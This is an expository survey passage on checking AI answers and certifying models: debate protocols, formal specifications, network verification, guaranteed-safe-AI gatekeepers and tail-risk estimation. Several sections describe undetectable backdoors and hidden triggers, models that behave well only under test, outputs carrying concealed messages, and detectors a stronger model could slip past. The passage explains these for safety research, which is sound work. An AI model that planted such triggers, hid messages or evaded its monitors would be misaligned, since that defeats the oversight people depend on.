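The number of raters stays fixed if small changes in their opinions cause only small changes in the final result, but that number can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, the disputed step needs about 20 million judgments if the final probability changes no more than the raters' opinions do. A tighter proof could probably lower that figure.

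The larger problem is that the guarantee counts an answer as right if people would approve every step. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, the wrong answer wins, and more debates won't change that. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors list a flawed judge as an open problem. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgment accurately. In their plan, humans take part only in training. When the system is in use, it accepts Alice's answer unless Bob reports a flaw, so its safety on a given question depends on whether Bob, a trained network, detects any flaw in that answer.

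Writing out every step can take a lot of work. In other forms of debate, Alice splits her claim into a few smaller ones, Bob picks one of them to split further, and so on until a person can judge what is left. A dishonest Alice can exploit this. Suppose she claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides all possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller-Rabin test and know that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to say which range contains a factor. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it also came up in experiments with human debaters.

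In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If neither of them knows which of ten claims is false, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, and Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him. The drawback is that an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small errors in its parts. "Most studies show that the drug works" survives a few bad studies, but a long mathematical proof fails if one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical steps in Lean.

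This distributional result shows that training rewards a debater who is right on nearly all questions from some distribution, but not that the judge can tell who is right on each question. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of a stable argument. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the mistake.

### One prover and a judge who makes mistakes

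In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They return to a single prover who may lie. No such method can work for every computation that uses human judgment. If the result depends on each of 10,000 judgments, the prover can lie about one of them, and a verifier who checks only a few will almost certainly miss it.

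Chen and colleagues therefore require the result to be robust, so that it stays the same even if, say, 1% of the judgments change. To get a wrong result accepted, the prover has to falsify more than 100 judgments, and the probability that 500 random spot checks miss all of them is below 0.7%. An interactive proof covers the rest of the computation. The guarantee holds for every input, and in some versions it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It still depends on the human judgments being correct.

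Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for human mistakes. A person checks one detail of the model's argument at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed. If the application has known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person misjudges a check, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model outputs.

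Getting those limits can be hard. If a conference schedule violates one of its 50 requirements, it still passes a randomly chosen check 98% of the time. Finding the conflict with 99% probability takes 228 random checks, so it is better to check all 50 requirements. Random checks save work only when one mistake makes many of the possible checks fail, as a single wrong entry does in Freivalds' method. More checks also mean more chances to reject a true claim. If a true claim passes each round 99% of the time, it passes all 20 rounds only about 82% of the time.

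Replacing the person with another language model is cheaper, but then nobody can prove the limits. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier model's verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions.

### When the specification is wrong

A checker needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what counts as a right answer. For a matrix product, C = AB is the whole specification. Most software tasks are harder to specify. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of sorting every third element of a list, starting with the first, and leaving the others alone. The list 5, 6, 3, 4 should become 4, 6, 3, 5. The specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the other positions be unchanged, and that the elements in every third position be in order.

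If the author forgets the first condition, the checker also accepts 0, 6, 3, 0 every time, and its soundness proof is still correct. A programmer would be unlikely to write a program that outputs zeros, but training on the checker's verdicts rewards any output that passes, so it could well produce a model that outputs them.

Yang and colleagues had six language models write specifications for 164 small programming tasks. They counted a specification as good if a model could prove that it allowed the known correct outputs and couldn't prove that it allowed any of the known wrong ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, succeeded on 28% of the tasks. That figure probably understates the quality of the specifications. Even when human experts wrote the specifications, the best model could prove that the correct outputs were allowed on only 30% of the tasks, so many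 of the failures may come from difficult proofs.

Koomullil tested an AI agent that worked with files in a closed test environment, where Lean checked each action against formal rules before it could run. The rules blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the test inserted and no legitimate ones, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The other 33% of the unsafe actions got past the formal rules because the rules didn't cover them. There is no agreed set of rules for checking whether a chatbot's answer is harmless.

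### Inputs the system can't answer

A checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound, so soundness doesn't guarantee that a wrapped system will ever give an answer. How often it does depends on the generator, and for a trained model that rate can only be claimed for a distribution of inputs. The 96% for common divisors is an average over pairs from one distribution, and someone who finds a pair on which the model's proof is always faulty will get a refusal every time.

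The training data can create such gaps. For many problems, finding a solution is hard, but building a problem from a known solution is easy. Amit and colleagues give the example of a large prime p together with the factors of p − 1, which some cryptographic software needs. Factoring p − 1 is generally hard, but a program can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. They warn that a model trained on such examples may learn patterns from the way the program builds them. It could then fail on a prime that was not built this way.

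Few tasks have a fallback as convenient as schoolbook multiplication. When a search for a Lean proof fails, the user doesn't learn whether the statement is false or the proof is hard to find. A mathematician can accept that, but software controlling a car's brakes must act within a fraction of a second. Its designers need a default action for when the checker rejects the model's choice, and the obvious default, braking hard, is dangerous on an icy road.

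## Arguments over certifying a trained model for every input

Checking each answer works only if someone can define a right answer and afford to test for it every time. A more ambitious aim is to certify the model before anyone uses it, by proving that

for every input x in a set X, the output M(x) has the property ψ.

If X contained everything a user could type and ψ meant "does no harm", such a proof would cover the model's general behavior. So far, researchers have proved such statements only for small sets X and precisely defined properties.

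### What verifiers can prove about a network

Most proofs about neural networks concern *local robustness*, meaning that the network gives the same label to every picture within a small distance of a given one. Unlike randomized smoothing guarantees, these proofs cover the original network without added noise and have no error probability.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how the leading tools bound a network's outputs. The simplest method computes a range for every number inside the network. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these two results, the method gives a range of −4 to 4 for the total. The total is actually 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but the method doesn't track how the two results depend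 on the same inputs. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Better methods preserve this connection by carrying linear formulas in the original inputs through the network.

Ranges that are too wide can prevent a proof but can't produce a false one. To get a definite answer, a tool splits the problem into two cases for each neuron that could be either on or off, and computes new ranges for each case. With 100 undecided neurons, there could be 2^100 cases. The general problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU neurons, so a method that is fast on every network would also solve satisfiability quickly.

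Thirteen tools took part in the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The competition rules also changed because of rounding. Many tools prove statements about exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The new rules require the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the limits. A network's output very close to a limit can still differ from what the proof assumes.

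A network's size can also make it hard to certify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 GB of memory, or half that on each of two graphics processors, to compute bounds for a network with a single layer of 262,144 neurons. By dividing the work differently, they completed a proof for a deeper network that sorts small pictures into 100 categories.

For language models, the set of inputs is the bigger problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only sends prompts may have to try every input in X, which also follows from the earlier query bound. A proof over all inputs is practical only if X has a simple structure, for example if it consists of all the strings that match a certain pattern.

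It may be easier to replace the network than to certify it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a small example in which a model had learned to add numbers. An automated method worked out the model's algorithm and wrote it as Python code, and a verification tool proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. The proof covers the code, which can be used instead of the network. Nobody has extracted code like this for everything a chatbot does.

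### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The best-known argument for going further comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has four premises:

1. Tests alone can't justify high confidence that a powerful AI system is safe.
2. Developers of dangerous technology should have to justify such confidence.
3. A proof can justify it, if it is based on a good model of the world and a good definition of safety.
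4. People can build these components in time, with help from AI.

As evidence that testing can miss problems, the paper cites ChatGPT, whose safety measures users got around within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. A self-driving car that completes a million test miles without an accident may still become less safe if other drivers start driving more aggressively around it. A capable model might also recognize a test and behave well only during it.

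The argument about responsibility is an analogy with engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The proof needs three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model is necessary because harm depends on what an output causes. For example, whether advice to mix two cleaning products is dangerous depends on chemistry, which isn't in the text of the advice.

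A world model can be imprecise and still useful if it is correct. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, or allow for people acting in any of a thousand ways, all of which the verifier must then check. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. For an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about 90%. Agustin Martinez Suñe therefore objects to critics who describe the approach as guaranteeing a failure rate of zero.

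The premise that the components can be built in time has become more plausible for the verifier. In 2024, proofs of complicated software required a great deal of expert labor, and Dalrymple and colleagues could only predict that AI would take over much of it. AI can now write very long formal proofs, such as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Progress on writing specifications has been slower, and most attempts in Yang and colleagues' tests fell short even for small programming tasks.

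### A guard around the model

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach does not require a proof about a large model's weights. Their co-author Nora Ammann explained in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees concern the formal world model, and she largely agreed with a critic that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about. The AI system has to submit its output with a proof that it is safe, and a simple program, the *gatekeeper*, lets the output through only if the proof is valid. This is the wrapper from the previous section with a world model added. The guarantee holds for every input, however the AI system behaves, if the world model and the specification are right.

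A gatekeeper could also allow a risky system to control a machine. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simple, cautious one. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the cautious controller could still bring the machine back to safety after that step. If not, the cautious controller takes over immediately. The verifier therefore only has to look about two steps ahead, and nobody has to prove anything general about the advanced controller.

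A clever system might hide a harmful message in an output that meets the specification. Ammann proposes accepting a solution only if it comes with a proof that no other solution is possible. The system can then communicate at most one bit, by giving the answer or refusing to. Few requests have exactly one acceptable answer, so she also suggests a looser version that limits how much choice the system has.

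The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 under the name Safeguarded AI, and has changed its plans twice. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who was running the programme, cancelled a phase that would have paid for a team to develop specialized AI systems, because he expected ordinary models to gain the needed abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for equipment such as power grids and water systems.

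In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million set aside for that phase had gone to tools for writing and checking formal models. The original plan also aimed to build an international consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind gatekeepers. Ammann considers such a consensus less likely to arrive in time. The first applications are in cybersecurity. If they succeed, they will produce software with proofs that hold for every input, which would limit what a hostile AI could break into, but they won't certify how a general-purpose model behaves.

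### Harm has no formal definition

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification will fail for the threats that matter most, because a proof applies only to symbols. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software causes only about a fifth of the risk.

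He also doubts that anyone can build the world model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, one would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the data to start such a simulation would also be difficult. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of one brain.

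Even with a perfect simulation, somebody would have to define harm. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider instead requiring that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. A simpler stand-in for harm may work in ordinary cases and fail once a system optimizes for it, much as training on a faulty checker rewards any output that passes.

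Ammann replies that a model can err on the side of caution. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check every protein it makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair would let it in. This rule would also ban some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds had objected to proposals of this kind in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

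Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 paper, proposes a simpler approach in a comment on Ammann's reply. Biosafety experts would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would come with a proof that it makes nothing else. The proof would need no biology, because the experts would have judged harm when they made the list.

| System | Possible specification | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
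| Image classifier | Same label for all pictures within a small distance | Whether the label is right |
| Program that translates code | New code behaves like the old code | Bugs in the old code |
| DNA synthesizer | Makes only sequences on an approved list | Mistakes in the list, and useful sequences missing from it |
| Chatbot | Never gives harmful advice | What "harmful" means |

The two sides largely agree on the last row. Ammann writes that formally specifying a chatbot's safety "seems intractable" because language is such an open domain, and she recommends the approach for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains in the discussion that advocates cite well-understood areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI to argue that they are necessary.

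### Triggers that no search can find

Even if someone wrote a satisfactory definition of harm, a model might still misbehave only on inputs that meet some rare condition, called a *trigger*. A certificate for every input has to rule out every trigger.

Some conditions are easy to check but practically impossible to meet on purpose. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a cryptographic hash function. Anyone can quickly compute an input's hash, but nobody knows an efficient way to find an input whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. A network that misbehaves only on such inputs would pass any feasible number of tests.

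Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed that whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key get any answer they want by slightly changing any input. No efficient program that only sends inputs and reads the answers can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if and only if one-way functions exist. A second result covers programs that can also read the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with a random first layer and under more specific hardness assumptions.

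These results imply that a sound certifier must reject nearly every clean model. Suppose a certifier approves clean models with probability p and backdoored ones with probability q. The two probabilities must be almost equal, because a noticeable difference would let someone use the certifier to tell the two kinds of model apart, which the theorem rules out. A sound certifier almost never approves a backdoored model, so q is close to zero, and p must be too.

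A certifier can't approve the clean models, even if they are safe, without also approving dangerous models that look the same. Testing has this problem too, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite hidden backdoors as a reason not to rely on tests. A gatekeeper avoids the problem because it blocks a harmful output even when a trigger caused it, provided the specification covers that harm.

### Who would plant a trigger?

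One reply is that the theorem concerns a dishonest trainer, while most developers don't want backdoors in their own models. NP-completeness also means only that some networks are hard to verify. Developers could design and train networks in ways that make proofs easier, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

The argument about p and q applies to a certifier who receives only the finished model. An honest developer knows more and could supply a proof with the model, just as a number's owner can prove that it is composite by revealing its factors. But while a single input can prove that a trigger exists, proving that none exists is like proving that a formula has no solution, and nobody knows of short proofs for all such cases. The developer would have to train a network for which a short proof exists.

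A well-intentioned developer's model can still have a trigger. The developer may buy data from someone who has tampered with it, or start from another company's model. The model could also develop a trigger that nobody planted. Hilton describes a model that checks in each conversation whether the year is 2032, behaves normally if it isn't, and does something completely different if it is. To set this off in a test, the developer would have to write fake documents from 2032 that the model would accept as real.

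Another reply is that the impossibility result depends on unproven assumptions. If one-way functions don't exist, the theorem's backdoors don't either. This is little comfort, since encryption with short keys would then fail as well. If P = NP, a fast exact verifier for ReLU networks would exist. Recent attacks on particular lattice problems hardly affect the general theorem, because it requires only that some one-way function exists.

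### Estimating the risk without finding the input

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to measure a catastrophe's probability when no search can find an example of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts with an input distribution D, a model M and a detector C that outputs 1 if an action is catastrophic. The goal is to estimate

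Pr over x drawn from D [C(M(x)) = 1]

by studying the network's structure, even if every sampled input is harmless.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if the model's output is extreme in 20 particular ways at once, and features inside the model produce each of these 1% of the time. If the features are independent, all 20 occur together with probability (1/100)^20 = 10^−40. That probability is too small to measure by testing, but calculating it doesn't require finding an input that causes the alarm.

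The estimate could also help detect models that only pretend to be safe. If such a model mistakes a test for real use once in a trillion tests, a billion tests would have only a 0.1% chance of exposing it. But a catastrophic plan is so complicated that a harmless model would almost never produce one by accident, so even a rough estimate could be enough to tell the two models apart.

The independence assumption is the weak point, as it was for Knight and Leveson's programs. The simplest approach estimates the distribution of each layer's activations from the distribution for the layer before. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks that the two results match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track how the first result depends on the input treats the two as separate coin flips and estimates a 50%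 chance of a match. The Alignment Research Center regards this layer-by-layer approach as fundamentally flawed and uses it mainly to explain the problem.

A trigger based on satisfiability shows what a good estimate could look like. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its input is a solution to a certain formula with three variables per clause. A random setting of the variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, it would satisfy a formula with C clauses with probability (7/8)^C. For one formula with five variables and three clauses, this estimate is 67%, and the true figure is 62.5% (20 of 32 settings). For a large formula, counting the solutions is impractical, but (7/8)^C is still the correct average over randomly chosen formulas.

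That average is not a reliable guide to a formula that someone chose to cause trouble. The Alignment Research Center hopes that the process that selected the formula left information that an estimator could use. Training found the dangerous condition with limited computation, so a second process of similar size might follow the training step by step and update its estimate as the model changes. This is a research goal, and no such method exists for a trained language model.

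In Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments, importance sampling did better than methods based on a model's internal activations. The researchers then turned to much simpler networks. In October 2025 Hilton reported a method that estimates the probability that all the output neurons are on in a one-layer network with normally distributed inputs. With 30 independent neurons, that probability would be about one in a billion. The researchers proved that the method's accuracy improves with computation at least as fast as random sampling's does, and in tests it improved slightly faster. They were also close to having a similar method for the average output of deeper networks, but only those with random weights. Trained networks are much harder because training adds structure that a method would have to find.

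Hilton's team conjectures that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. They call this the *matching sampling principle*. The method may need to be given a hint, such as the location of a backdoor, because finding it without help can be impossible. If the conjecture is true, someone who had the hint could use it to show where the danger is, though the theorem of Goldwasser and her co-authors implies that an outsider still could not find the hint.

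Even a perfect estimate would give only a distributional guarantee. Hilton recommends using a broad distribution, for example by filling in names and dates at random in documents from 2032, so that at least a few of them would convince the model that they are genuine. An attacker's input could still lie outside the distribution. The Alignment Research Center also describes a misaligned model that waits for a particular event that it expects but the testers don't. If the distribution leaves out that event, the estimate will be far too low.

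The detector can fail too. It might be a weaker, trusted model that gets extra time to examine each action, and a stronger model could find a harmful action that the detector never recognizes. If the detector also wrongly flags a harmless model's actions more often than a deceptive model makes a mistake, the estimates won't distinguish the two.

### Whether alignment needs a worst-case standard

Safety may also not require a certificate for every input. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes an opponent who searches for failures from a training process that may produce a dangerous model by chance, and admits he had confused the two.

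By this reasoning, whether to expect a hidden trigger in an ordinarily trained network depends on how often training produces one, not on whether such a network is possible. The possibility is enough to worry about when the model comes from an untrusted seller, who can choose to build in a trigger.

Shlegeris also defends work on scenarios that probably won't happen. He doesn't think a terrorist is likely to join the people who label a model's training data, but there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%. It can therefore make sense to prevent each of them, even if none is likely on its own.

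Some researchers replied that most worst-case assumptions make machine learning problems impossible to solve. No learner can predict well if the truth can be anything, so every useful guarantee has to assume something about the world. They would rather study how real models behave and rely on the patterns continuing. A model with the best possible worst case can also be useless in practice, like a chatbot that never gives harmful advice because it refuses every request.

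Others answered that a worst-case standard can be reasonable if it requires little. Nobody can expect a robot to do every task correctly in every situation, but it might be possible to build one that never deliberately kills anyone. The result of Goldwasser and her co-authors means that an outsider who receives only the finished robot may be unable to verify that it meets this standard, but it doesn't rule out building such a robot.
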